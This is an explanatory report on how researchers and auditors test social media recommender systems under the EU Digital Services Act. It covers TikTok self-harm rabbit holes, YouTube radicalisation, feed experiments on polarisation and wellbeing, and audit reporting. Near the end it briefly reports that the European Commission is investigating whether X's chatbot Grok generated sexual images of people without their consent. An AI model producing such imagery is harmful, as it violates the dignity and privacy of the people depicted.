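| Labelling | Hashtags and descriptions; three people labelled 540 videos | People | A language model; one person checked 100 videos |

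### What lingering does to the feed

In Amnesty's 2023 test, mental-health videos reached 40% to 55% of the feed between the fifth and eighth days for US accounts that rewatched them, but stayed under 10% for accounts with wider interests. In January 2026, Jamie and colleagues found that these videos made up about 45% of the feed for accounts that watched them longer, 16% to 20% for accounts that treated all videos alike, and 11% to 13% for accounts that skipped them. The two teams identified relevant videos in different ways, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on one list of hashtags.

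Many videos about mental health are harmless or helpful. When Amnesty's reviewers labelled 540 videos, they judged 17% of those from the first day and 44% of those from the tenth to be potentially harmful. These widely quoted figures come from only four accounts. About half of the "potentially harmful" videos showed people talking about their own anxiety, depression or self-harm without romanticising it. Amnesty counted them because it thought large numbers of them could make a vulnerable child feel worse, but a support community might post the same videos. Only about 4% of the 540 videos glamorised or trivialised depression or self-harm, encouraged it, or described plans for suicide. The evidence for a rabbit hole is therefore stronger for mental-health videos than for self-harm videos.

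In 2025, Amnesty International researchers exported the viewing history of an account they had run by hand and replayed the first part of it on new accounts, playing each video for the same length of time. They waited 30 minutes for the recommender to update, then collected 201 recommendations per account without watching or skipping any, so that the measurement wouldn't influence the feed. They did this for five lengths of history, with two accounts for each.

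When sad videos that the original account had watched made up 4.9% of the copied history, almost 13% of the new recommendations were sad. When they made up 7.6%, 16% of the recommendations were sad. Watching videos about self-harm and suicide also led to more of them, but the effect was weaker. Amnesty calculated its margins of error as if the 402 recommendations for each length of history were independent, but they came from two accounts, so the true margins are probably wider.

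The three accounts that a researcher ran by hand produced more alarming results. Within 20 minutes, nearly everything in each feed was about mental health, and within three hours every account had received videos expressing suicidal thoughts. TikTok had written in its 2024 risk assessment that it prevents concentrated runs of videos on subjects such as sadness and hopelessness, but Amnesty saw no sign that it did.

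Jamie and colleagues also tested whether the feed responds differently to people who seek help and people who express distress. On the first day, half of their accounts searched for phrases such as "depression help" and the other half for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely". The type of search made little difference to the number of mental-health videos that followed. But among accounts that kept watching, those that had searched for help received more supportive videos than harmful ones, while the reverse was true for those that had expressed distress. Every group received some harmful videos.

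The evidence doesn't support the paper's further conclusion that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed. The paper bases this on the fact that mental-health videos never disappeared from the feeds of accounts that skipped them. But every account had made such a search, so the results don't show whether an account that had never searched would also have received 11%. Including a few accounts that made no search would have tested this with little extra work.

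TikTok has mostly replied by describing its safety measures. In 2023 it told Amnesty that it directs some searches to sources of help, lets users refresh their feeds and works with mental-health organisations. It didn't comment on the 2025 findings before publication. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) writes that the company has repeatedly disputed findings like Amnesty's by pointing to its rules and user tools. When the European Commission made a similar accusation in November 2026, TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate". Outsiders can't check that claim without figures from TikTok on how often these rabbit holes occur.

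### Other scenarios need other designs

The feed that a new account receives can be the main result of an audit, although the rabbit-hole tests use it only as a starting point. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) audited YouTube to investigate caregivers' worry in Kyrgyzstan that it was steering their children away from Kyrgyz videos and towards Russian ones. The researchers used simulated accounts to record what YouTube presents to new users across the country before they have shown any interests. They also tested strategies that Kyrgyz users thought might change the recommendations. This political scenario concerns culture and language, so the auditor has to vary the account's location and label the language of each video, but the video's mood hardly matters.

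An election scenario adds a deadline. The auditor would have to run accounts with different political interests at the same time, because the videos available a week later might be about a different scandal. Nobody can properly repeat the audit after the election, so keeping a record of every video is especially important.

To test the scenario that TikTok fails to protect minors, auditors should use accounts that behave identically and differ only in stated age. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) compares youth and adult accounts this way, with and without searches for terms close to harmful subjects. Results conflict. Jamie and colleagues cite one audit in which the two age groups saw harmful videos at almost the same rate, and another in which minors sometimes saw more.

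An auditor can also test a mitigation measure by copying accounts. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) gives duplicate accounts in TikTok's mobile app an identical start, then compares feed controls such as the "Not Interested" button. According to the paper, a button can have a detectable effect and still do much less than users expect.

The auditor needs data donation to find out what young adults actually see. EU data-protection law lets people request the data a platform holds on them, which they can then give to researchers. Mosnar and colleagues describe two such studies of TikTok from 2024. In one, Zannettou and colleagues used donated viewing histories and found that people didn't watch most videos to the end. In the other, Vombatkere and colleagues combined donations with simulated accounts and estimated that TikTok chose 30% to 50% of videos based on the user's interests and behaviour.

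A donation study has no script, so the auditor has to rely largely on recruitment to find users who match the scenario. For the TikTok scenario, the auditor would have to ask donors whether they were in a personal crisis. If donors in crisis saw different videos from other donors, the auditor still would not know whether the feed had pushed those videos or the donors had looked for them.

### Does YouTube radicalise people?

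Researchers have argued for years about the same ambiguity on YouTube, where the fear is that recommendations lead users from ordinary political videos to extremist ones. In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues ran one of the largest tests, with 100,000 simulated accounts. Each account watched 100 videos from one of five political positions, for 30 seconds per video. The researchers then recorded the account's home page, chose a starting video and had the account follow YouTube's "up next" recommendations.

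To place a video politically, they found the people who had posted it on Twitter and counted how many well-known liberals (L) and conservatives (C) those people followed:

slant = (C − L) / (C + L)

If the people sharing a video followed 18 of the conservatives and 2 of the liberals, the video's slant would be (18 − 2) / 20 = 0.8, which is in the furthest-right category.

The 2022 paper concluded that YouTube led users, especially right-leaning ones, to increasingly radical videos. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, the 2023 journal version by Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, reached a much milder conclusion. It found that YouTube recommended videos that matched an account's politics. For the accounts furthest to the right, the first video on the home page was also from the furthest-right category about 65% of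 the time. But following the recommendations led to videos that were only slightly more extreme. The share from conspiracist, extremist and other problematic channels grew, but never exceeded 2.5%.

Even so, more than 36% of the accounts received at least one recommendation from such a channel. The two figures are compatible because the chance of seeing at least one rises with each recommendation. If each recommendation has a 2.5% chance of coming from a problematic channel, someone who receives 20 has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.975²⁰). A campaigner could accurately quote the 36% and YouTube the 2.5%, so a good scenario would specify in advance whether the harm comes from seeing one such video or many.

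Studies of real people's browsing have generally given less support to the radicalisation theory. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) summarises studies that followed users for many months. On average, people did not watch more radical content over time, and those who watched it also tended to visit similar sites, which suggests that they already had a taste for it. However, these studies recorded only what people clicked on, so they couldn't show what else YouTube had offered or what people would have watched without recommendations.

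Hosseinmardi and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. From the viewing histories of a panel of almost 88,000 Americans, they selected 125, chosen to include many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history they ran four accounts, which all watched the same 60 videos from it. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the other three followed the recommender by simple rules, such as always taking the top suggestion. The difference between what the first account watched and what the other three watched is an estimate of how much the person's own choices mattered.

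The accounts that followed the recommender ended up watching less partisan videos than the real person had, and the gap was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the home page.

This is good evidence that YouTube wasn't pushing most people towards extremism in 2021 and 2022. It doesn't show that the recommender had no part in forming their tastes, because the real histories already included choices people had made from YouTube's recommendations. An average can also hide a few people for whom the feed made things worse. The result shouldn't be applied to TikTok, where a user sees the next video without choosing it from a list. Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, who wrote the 2026 TikTok study with one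 other researcher, also worked on this one, so the contrast between the two results is unlikely to merely reflect the sympathies of rival research teams.

### Do simulated accounts behave enough like people?

Platforms often object, with some justification, that simulated accounts don't behave like people. Hardly anyone watches every sad video twice and skips everything else, and Mosnar and colleagues, who run such accounts themselves, accept that the accounts' behaviour is often artificial. Auditors reply that they want to know what the system will do when someone behaves in a particular way, not to imitate a typical user.

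The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. One is that if someone behaves like the test accounts, the feed will fill with sad videos. The other is that many people behave that way. A simulated account can establish only the first, and it can do so however most people behave. To say how probable the harm is or how many people it affects, an auditor also needs to know how common the behaviour is. Rare behaviour can still matter on a large service. If one in a thousand of ten million young users behaved like the test accounts, that would be 10,000 people.

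A stronger version of the platforms' objection is that the rabbit hole might vanish once the test accounts behave a little more realistically. Amnesty International found some evidence for this in 2023. One group of accounts rewatched videos about both mental health and ordinary subjects such as pets and travel, and these accounts did not fall into a rabbit hole. Mental-health videos made up less than 1% of their feeds in the US and at most 1.4% in Kenya.

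Amnesty's explanation is that the list of ordinary terms was three times as long as the list of mental-health terms, and that there are probably far more videos about ordinary subjects, so the accounts may have signalled only a faint interest in mental health. That is plausible, but how strong the interest has to be remains unclear. The 2025 study doesn't answer this. Sad videos made up only about 5% of its shortest history, but the account that the researchers had copied skipped everything unrelated to sadness or mental health, which sends TikTok a very different signal from watching one sad video in twenty and enjoying the other nineteen.

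Artificial behaviour can also make a feed look safer than it is. Amnesty's accounts never liked, shared or followed anything. "They just watched it," Piotr Sapiezynski, who worked on the 2025 analysis, told Northeastern University. A real teenager would probably send the recommender more signals. Software that relies on hashtags also misses sad music and captions, which people notice immediately. In 2023, feeds that a researcher scrolled by hand turned into rabbit holes in under 21 minutes, while the automated accounts' feeds took four to five hours.

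Three further tests could largely settle the dispute.

The first would compare simulated accounts with those of real people. Volunteers would donate their TikTok histories, and the auditor would copy each history onto a new account, as Amnesty did with its own. Over the following week, the new account would repeat the volunteer's viewing as closely as possible. The auditor would then compare the share of self-harm videos in the two feeds. This is possible because TikTok's data export lists every recommended video, including skipped ones, according to Amnesty International. Similar shares would be strong evidence that simulated accounts are realistic enough. If the copies received far more self-harm videos than the volunteers, TikTok's objection would be right. The auditor should compare shares rather than individual videos, since even two accounts with identical instructions receive mostly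 different videos.

The second test would vary how much interest the accounts show in sad videos. Some accounts would linger on every sad video and others on half or a tenth of them, and all the accounts would also watch football or cooking videos. This would show how much interest it takes before the feed starts to recommend more and more sad videos, if it does so at all.

Finally, someone has to count the people beyond that point. TikTok could do this from its own records, and vetted researchers could request the data under Article 40 of the DSA. Data donations alone would probably not be enough, because people in a crisis are rare and may not volunteer. In the YouTube panel, only about 1% of histories were mainly far-right, so the researchers needed tens of thousands of people to find enough such histories.

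As with "excessive", both sides should agree in advance on how many affected users would be too many.

### Detection and terms of service

Platforms try to remove fake accounts because manipulation campaigns use them, but this can also ruin audits that rely on such accounts. TikTok disabled nine of Amnesty's 20 Kenyan accounts before their final session in 2023. Only two Kenyan accounts remained in the group that was supposed to focus on increasingly depressive videos. One of them fell into a deep rabbit hole of such videos, so the group's average depends almost entirely on that account.

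TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts during their audit and another 15 afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the team couldn't run the audit there. They suspect their proxy servers caused the bans, because the servers were supposed to make an account appear to be in a particular country but were sometimes located in another. Most of the accounts banned later had only watched videos, without liking or following anything. Rabbit-hole audits depend on that behaviour, so they may lose more accounts than other audits.

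A platform could also restrict an account without closing it, or in principle show a suspected test account a cleaner feed. Researchers can check whether the platform registered the account's behaviour by requesting the account's data afterwards. When Amnesty did this in 2025, 10% to 15% of the videos its automated accounts had watched were missing from the data, and it excluded them from its calculations. This check wouldn't reveal a cleaner feed, but comparing the feed with donated ones might.

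Creating simulated accounts may also breach a platform's terms of service. Mosnar and colleagues argue that Article 40(12) of the DSA permits it for research into systemic risks. Article 40(12) requires platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly accessible data, but it doesn't mention simulated accounts, and a platform could argue that a personalised feed isn't public. In the US, university lawyers reviewed the YouTube audit by Haroon and colleagues and cited precedent for the view that it broke neither the law nor YouTube's terms, but auditors without a legal department take a bigger risk.

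Precautions against misuse can make an audit harder to repeat. Jamie and colleagues didn't release their automation scripts, because someone could use them to reproduce harmful feeds. Another team would therefore have to rebuild the test from the paper.

### How long a result lasts

In early 2025, Mosnar and colleagues repeated tests that other researchers had run on TikTok more than three years earlier. The earlier studies found that following a creator influenced the feed most, and that watching a video past the three-quarter mark had little extra effect. In the new tests, watch time had the strongest influence, and watching a video four times had much more effect than watching it once.

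TikTok may have changed its recommender in the meantime. It's also possible that some of the earlier accounts watched the wrong videos for longer, or that TikTok's website failed to register the new accounts' follows. Because the earlier teams hadn't released the videos their accounts had seen, Mosnar and colleagues couldn't tell a change in the algorithm from a change in what people were posting.

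The two Amnesty studies are also hard to compare. In 2023, up to 44% of the labelled videos were potentially harmful, while the highest figure for the automated accounts in 2025 was 21.4%. However, the later accounts were in another country and copied a fixed history instead of reacting to each new video, some of the original videos had disappeared, and the reviewers used narrower categories. The figures therefore don't show whether the risk has fallen, although TikTok could present them as a drop of more than half. To find out, somebody would have to repeat the 2023 test in the US and Kenya with the same rules for behaviour and labelling.

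## Testing from inside and linking exposure to harm

Simulated accounts can show that TikTok recommends more sad videos to someone who lingers on them, but they can't show whether the videos harm people, because no real person is watching. To find that out, somebody has to give similar people different feeds and compare their wellbeing. Platforms are in the best position to do this. Pappalardo and colleagues note that platforms routinely run such experiments to compare recommenders and increase engagement, but restrict outsiders' access to the results.

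### Holding users out of a feature

The simplest platform experiment is a holdout, in which the platform withholds a feature from a randomly chosen group of users. Random selection should make this group similar on average to the remaining users in age, mood and interests, so a later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance is probably due to the feature.

Twitter, now X, ran a very large holdout. When it began ranking the home timeline in 2016, it left a random 1% of users with a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared that group with a sample of users who had ranked timelines. For any set of tweets, they calculated:

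amplification = (share of ranked-timeline users who saw the tweets / share of chronological users who saw them) − 1

If 3% of the first group and 2% of the second saw a party's tweets, the amplification would be 3/2 − 1 = 50%.

The team applied this to tweets by legislators in seven countries in 2020. In six of them, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, it amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

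Huszár and colleagues, several of whom worked at Twitter, couldn't explain the gap between left and right, but suggested that parties might use Twitter differently. This holdout compared the whole ranking system with no ranking at all, so it couldn't show which part of the system, or which habit of the parties, was responsible. To find out, Twitter would have had to vary one part at a time.

Ranking also affected the chronological group indirectly, because its members saw tweets that people with ranked timelines had retweeted. The true effect of ranking was therefore probably larger than the measured one. The study measured only what people saw, so it couldn't show whether anyone's opinions changed.

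### Effects on political attitudes

Researchers can measure effects on people by adding surveys to the experiment. Academics and Meta staff did this with consenting Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 US election. Meta couldn't block publication, and the lead academics had the final say on the analysis.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave some users chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes didn't change significantly. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users, also for three months. They cut posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups to 36% of the treated group's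 feed, compared with 54% in the control group. They found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party.

The team could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations (SD) or more. An SD measures how widely people's scores vary, and a rise of 0.12 SD would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

Researchers later ran three experiments on users of X without the company's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to change users' feeds after X had sent them. An AI model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another.

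In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five new ranking algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. One inserted news from reliable outlets, and the others promoted posts that might reduce hostility between the parties.

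The table gives feelings in degrees on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Participants | Time with changed feed | Effect on hostility between parties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 colder with more |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | About 7 weeks | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Gap between feelings towards the two parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

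The results conflict less than they seem to. Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostile content people saw, while Gauthier and colleagues switched the whole algorithm on or off, which changed many things at once. Stray and colleagues also found an average effect of only 0.027 SD on their polarisation index, far too small for the Facebook experiment to have ruled out.

An effect that small could be a fluke. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and if none of them had changed, there would be up to a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level. But the estimates for all five algorithms showed less polarisation, and the change in degrees is similar to the one Piccardi and colleagues found. Stray's team compares it to about two and a half years of rising polarisation in the US. The same change would move someone in the middle of the population only to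 the 51st percentile. An auditor should report both comparisons, since both are accurate.

Gauthier and colleagues did find a different political effect. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 0.12 SD more conservative in their views on policy and current events, including the war in Ukraine. Those who switched the other way didn't move back, probably because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed.

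This may also explain why chronological feeds had so little effect in 2020, since by then most users had spent years with an algorithmic feed. But only about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, and they may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

An auditor who switches a feed off can therefore learn whether removing it helps, but not whether it did harm. Twitter's holdout group would have been much better for testing for harm, because its members had never had a ranked timeline, but nobody seems to have surveyed them as part of the 2021 study.

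### Effects on mental health

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people feel better when they see less abuse, in a study of 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. For six weeks, a browser extension hid posts and comments that a classifier rated as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion.

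Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 SD, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect, so the cause wasn't simply that people had less to read.

The researchers' main explanation is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 SD. Rude posts often come from friends or political allies, and hiding them also hides what those people are talking about. In line with this, the effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around subjects rather than personal connections.

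Other experiments had different results. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being from their algorithms. Piccardi and colleagues found that people felt less angry and sad while scrolling through a feed with fewer hostile posts, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey.

These results show that an auditor can't assume that less exposure means less harm. They also make the scenario about a support community losing its videos more plausible, since removing upsetting posts can evidently take away companionship too. They don't show that videos about self-harm are good for anyone, because the participants were adults on desktop computers and the hidden posts were mostly a different kind of content.

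An experiment on the TikTok scenario would recruit young adults in a personal crisis and break up runs of self-harm videos for a random half of the participants. All participants would answer standard depression questionnaires before and after. It would be unethical to give anyone more of these videos. Nyhan and colleagues similarly chose to reduce like-minded posts rather than increase them. TikTok would probably have to run the experiment itself, because these browser extensions don't reach phone apps.

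Researchers can sometimes learn from a change a platform has already made. Mandile, in *The Dark Side of Social Media*, used a long-running Dutch survey to compare people with Instagram accounts and people who used other platforms, before and after Instagram introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016. This method requires no cooperation from the company. But anything else that affected only Instagram users around the same time would look like an effect of the algorithm.

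### When an average hides the people at risk

A feed can have a small average effect even if it seriously harms a small share of its users. Suppose that 2% of users are in a personal crisis, and that the feed raises their scores on a depression scale by 0.5 standard deviations (SD) but has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 SD.

An experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect that small. Ruling out an average effect of 0.12 SD, as the Facebook experiment did for political attitudes, would not help, because the 2% would have to get worse by 6 SD to raise the average that much.

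If the researchers instead identified people in crisis beforehand and studied only them, about 63 in each group would be enough, but they would have to screen roughly 6,300 users to find that many. This would cost much less than surveying 314,000, but it would still be expensive. Three of the five algorithms came from a competition whose call for entries, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), put the cost of recruiting and paying participants at about $50,000 per algorithm.

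An auditor who measures only the average effect of a change to a recommender system can wrongly conclude that it protected everyone. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment in India with a platform similar to TikTok. The platform replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million users with randomly chosen posts and left the feeds of another 6 million unchanged. Views of toxic posts, mainly abuse of India's Muslim minority, fell by an average of 27% in a month. Among users who had previously seen the most toxic posts, views fell by 49%, from 38 to about 19. But users who had previously seen the fewest saw 13 instead of 10.

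Even the drop among the heaviest viewers may overstate the benefit. These users spent less time on the platform and reported spending more time on other platforms, where they may have found similar posts.

It is therefore reasonable to respond to a null result by arguing that the harm falls on a vulnerable minority. But anyone whose scenario has failed can argue this, and can then make the same argument about a smaller minority. To prevent that, the scenario's author should define the vulnerable group before seeing the results, using a variable measured before the feed changes. The author should also state how large an effect would count as harm and what result would make them abandon the scenario.

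Suppose the experiment includes 250 people in crisis in each group and finds no difference between the groups. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.18 to 0.18 SD, which excludes the predicted 0.5. The author should accept that the scenario is wrong for people in crisis as defined. They could still propose that the harm falls on people in crisis who live alone, but that is a new scenario and needs new data, because searching the old data for a group that fits can turn up an effect by chance. If a feed has no effect on anyone, a researcher who checks 20 separate groups has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect.

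Nyhan and colleagues found that their results didn't vary with political ideology, digital literacy or earlier exposure to like-minded posts. Those groups were sensible choices for a study of polarisation, but the findings don't show how people in a crisis are affected. Gauthier and colleagues had too few participants to compare groups reliably.

Interviews can help researchers choose which group of teenagers to recruit for an experiment that measures effect size. University of Bristol's *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time* describes a study in which 27 British teenagers shared their real TikTok and Instagram feeds while researchers interviewed them. A sample of 27 is too small to provide an effect size itself.

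Narrowing the group also weakens the last part of the scenario, the wider impact. Serious harm to 2% of a feed's users would be a good reason to change the feed, but an average effect of 0.01 SD would be a poor explanation for a mental health crisis across a generation.

### From individuals to society

Adding up the effects on individuals may still misstate the effect on society, because people influence one another. If everyone's feed contained less hostility, people might share fewer hostile posts, and politicians and journalists might stop writing them. Stray and colleagues therefore expect that a change across a whole platform would reduce polarisation by more than they measured. That is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it, because the participants' friends and the people who wrote the posts they saw still had ordinary feeds.

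A platform could better estimate the effect of a feed change by making it for everyone in some randomly chosen regions and comparing them with the rest. Friends would then mostly have the same kind of feed, and local creators would have a reason to adapt. But the estimate would be less precise. If a platform has two million users in 20 regions, the experiment has only 20 units to compare, and an election or a scandal in one of them could distort the result.

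The existing experiments are also a weak basis for conclusions about Europe. Almost all of them took place in the US or India, and a scale that measures feelings towards two parties doesn't transfer easily to a country with eight.

### Testing a feature before launch

A platform can't use a holdout to predict the effects of a feature nobody has used yet. The usual compromise is a staged release, in which the platform gives the feature to a small random group and extends it to more users only if nothing goes wrong. For the planned dubbing feature, 30,000 users might get dubbed videos first, while staff look for mistranslated medical advice that has hurt someone.

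Finding no cases of a harm among n users would not rule it out, because its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 30,000 users that is 1 in 10,000, or 4,500 people on a service with 45 million users. The true rate could be even higher if the platform doesn't hear about every case, which is likely when the harm happens at home.

Some harms don't appear in a small trial. If a platform lets only a few of a Maltese video-maker's viewers watch dubbed videos from abroad, the video-maker loses hardly any of them. The platform would need to release dubbing to everyone in Malta to see the harm.

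A staged release also tests the feature on the public. The Commission has already taken action over a launch without the prior risk assessment that the DSA requires, so a trial on real users probably can't replace that assessment.

Simulation avoids the risk to real users. *ARTAI* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system that lets regulators and auditors test a recommender on artificial users. The auditor might create two groups with the same interests but slightly different histories on one subject. Each artificial user then selects items by simple rules, such as preferring whatever is at the top of the list. The recommender responds to these choices, and a classifier sorts the recommendations by subject so the auditor can see how they change over time.

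Testing with artificial users could reveal a rabbit hole before real users encounter it, provided the auditor has the platform's real recommender. It is less suited to showing harm, because an artificial user has only the feelings its designer programmed. Ruan and colleagues also report no comparison between their artificial users and real people.

Pappalardo and colleagues warn that simulations depend on strong assumptions and are poorly suited to revealing unexpected outcomes. In the Indian experiment, for example, people saw 27% fewer toxic posts but shared only 20% fewer, because they became more likely to share the ones they did see. A simulation that assumed a constant sharing rate would have predicted a 27% fall in shares. Time spent on the platform also fell by 35%, which a simulation would have missed if it treated time spent as fixed.

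Kalra used the results to build a model of how users behave and simulated policies that the platform couldn't try, such as diversifying only some users' feeds. In this model, cutting exposure to toxic posts by 1% reduces sharing by only 0.16%. A simulation based on observed behaviour deserves more trust than one based on guesses, but nobody has checked Kalra's predictions for the untried policies.

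Stray and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which other algorithms reduced polarisation, and their own experiment also found a reduction. This is weak support for the simulations, because polarisation could only rise, fall or stay the same. A better test would give a simulator only the data from before a past change, use it to predict the effects on different groups, and compare the predictions with what happened. An auditor could then attach a realistic margin of error to the simulator's forecasts for a new feature. Until a simulator has passed such a test, it is more useful for suggesting scenarios than for ruling them out.

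### What Article 40 has added

Vetted access under Article 40 of the DSA is supposed to make researchers less dependent on a company's goodwill or a browser extension. But none of the feed experiments described here relied on that access. The researchers worked with a platform, paid their own participants or used surveys.

This is partly because the Commission's detailed rules for vetted access took effect only in October 2025, and research of this kind is slow. Gauthier and colleagues finished their experiment in September 2023 and published it in February 2026. As of late 2026, Article 40 therefore matters more for the data researchers can request than for any evidence it has produced about harm to users.

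Vetted researchers can request data, but they can't make a platform change anyone's feed. The most valuable data to request may therefore be the results of experiments platforms have already run. For example, if TikTok has ever tested breaking up runs of similar videos, researchers could ask for the results for users who lingered on sad videos before the test began.

Those records would show what people watched and when they stopped, but probably not how they felt. Researchers could ask volunteers to complete a depression questionnaire several times over a few months and to let TikTok link their answers to its records of the experiment. Few people in a crisis may agree to that, and those who do may differ from those who don't. But the study would test for the harm directly among the people the scenario is about.

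## Reporting an audit and judging one

An audit report should let a sceptical reader repeat the test or show where it went wrong. Article 37 of the DSA sets minimum contents for reports on paid audits. The report must identify the platform, the auditor and the period covered, declare the auditor's interests, describe what the auditor examined and how, summarise the findings and list any outside parties the auditor consulted. It must also give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific changes and a timetable, and the platform then has a month to respond in an audit implementation report.

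A report can meet all these requirements and still be very hard to challenge. For example, a firm might write that it inspected the risk assessment and found a process for identifying risks. That may be true, but a reader couldn't tell from it whether the process missed any risks.

### What a reader needs

Meßmer and Degeling offer a fuller template, meant for outside researchers as well as paid firms. The table adapts their template and adds the scenarios the auditor set aside.

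| Part of the report | What it should contain | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Service and period | The products examined, their relevant features and the dates | Readers apply the result to a feed that has since changed |
| Scenarios | How the auditor found and ranked them, and which ones the auditor dropped and why | Readers can't tell a rejected risk from an overlooked one |
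| Methods | The measurements considered, the reasons for the choice, the code and the sample | Nobody can repeat the test |
| Results | Every planned measurement, with margins of error and the thresholds set beforehand | The auditor can report only the convenient ones |
| Limits | The users, languages and products that the results don't cover | People quote a finding about one feed as a verdict on the company |
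| Opinion and changes | How far the evidence supports the scenario, what should change and how to check that it worked | The platform decides for itself whether it has fixed the problem |

The dates matter because paid audits reach the public late. According to Google, the audit firm EY finished its second set of audits of the company's services on 27 August 2025. The audits covered June 2024 to May 2025, and the reports came out that November, when the oldest evidence was almost a year and a half old.

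Meßmer and Degeling also want auditors to compare what happened with what they planned. If a survey was supposed to reach 1,000 people and reached 300, a finding of "no effect" may only mean the sample was too small. They recommend an appendix with the questionnaires, code and raw data. If some of this material is too dangerous to publish, the auditor could give it to other researchers on request and explain in the report how to apply.

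### A better number and the same harm

Auditors need to choose the change they recommend as carefully as they design the test, because a platform can improve a measurement without helping anyone. Meßmer and Degeling warn about hashtag bans, for example. Suppose an auditor's accounts receive 1,000 videos, of which 60 are about self-harm, and 50 of those 60 carry a well-known hashtag. TikTok bans the hashtag, and people who post such videos switch to a misspelling. When the auditor repeats the test, the accounts receive no videos with the old hashtag but still receive 57 about self-harm.

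An auditor who counted hashtags would report that the problem had disappeared, although the accounts saw only 5% fewer of the videos. The platform may not have intended this, since its staff may have looked at the same count and believed that the ban had worked. To avoid the mistake, the auditor can recommend an outcome ("fewer than 20 self-harm videos per 1,000") instead of an action ("ban these hashtags"), and measure it by looking at the videos themselves.

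Figures about a platform's own activity are also easy to misread. In its 2026 risk assessment, TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) notes that it was unclear whether this was all the AI-generated content on the service. TikTok would have labelled almost all such videos if there were 80 million of them, but only a tenth if there were 757 million. A higher figure next year could mean better detection or more AI videos.

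### What platforms publish about their own risks

Platforms' risk assessments usually start from the four categories in the Act and divide them into smaller ones. They divide illegal content, for example, into terrorist content, hate speech, child sexual abuse material and breaches of copyright. Watolla found that very few social media companies define systemic risk, and that those that do stay close to the wording of the law. Meta went slightly further by adding its own category, "Deceptive and Misleading", for fraud and similar behaviour. The platforms' categories are narrower than the Act's, but most still name a kind of content without naming a mechanism.

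The latest assessments, from late 2026, include some more specific risks. Scott and Jahangir report that Snapchat added the risks that children under 13 might get access to the service and that criminals might recruit minors through it. The first is close to a testable scenario, since an auditor could check how easily a child can open an account with a false date of birth. The second identifies a victim and a harm, but a test would also need a mechanism, such as friend suggestions that introduce teenagers to strangers.

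X acknowledged in its 2026 assessment that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. But according to Scott and Jahangir, X mostly treated this as a risk from images made elsewhere, even though the Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, generated sexual images of people without their consent. An auditor who followed X's description would test how well the company removes uploaded images and might never test Grok.

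Meta wrote that it had "fully integrated" the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors. An auditor can't test that claim as a whole but can test individual guidelines, for example by opening an account with a stated age of 14 and checking whether location sharing is off by default.

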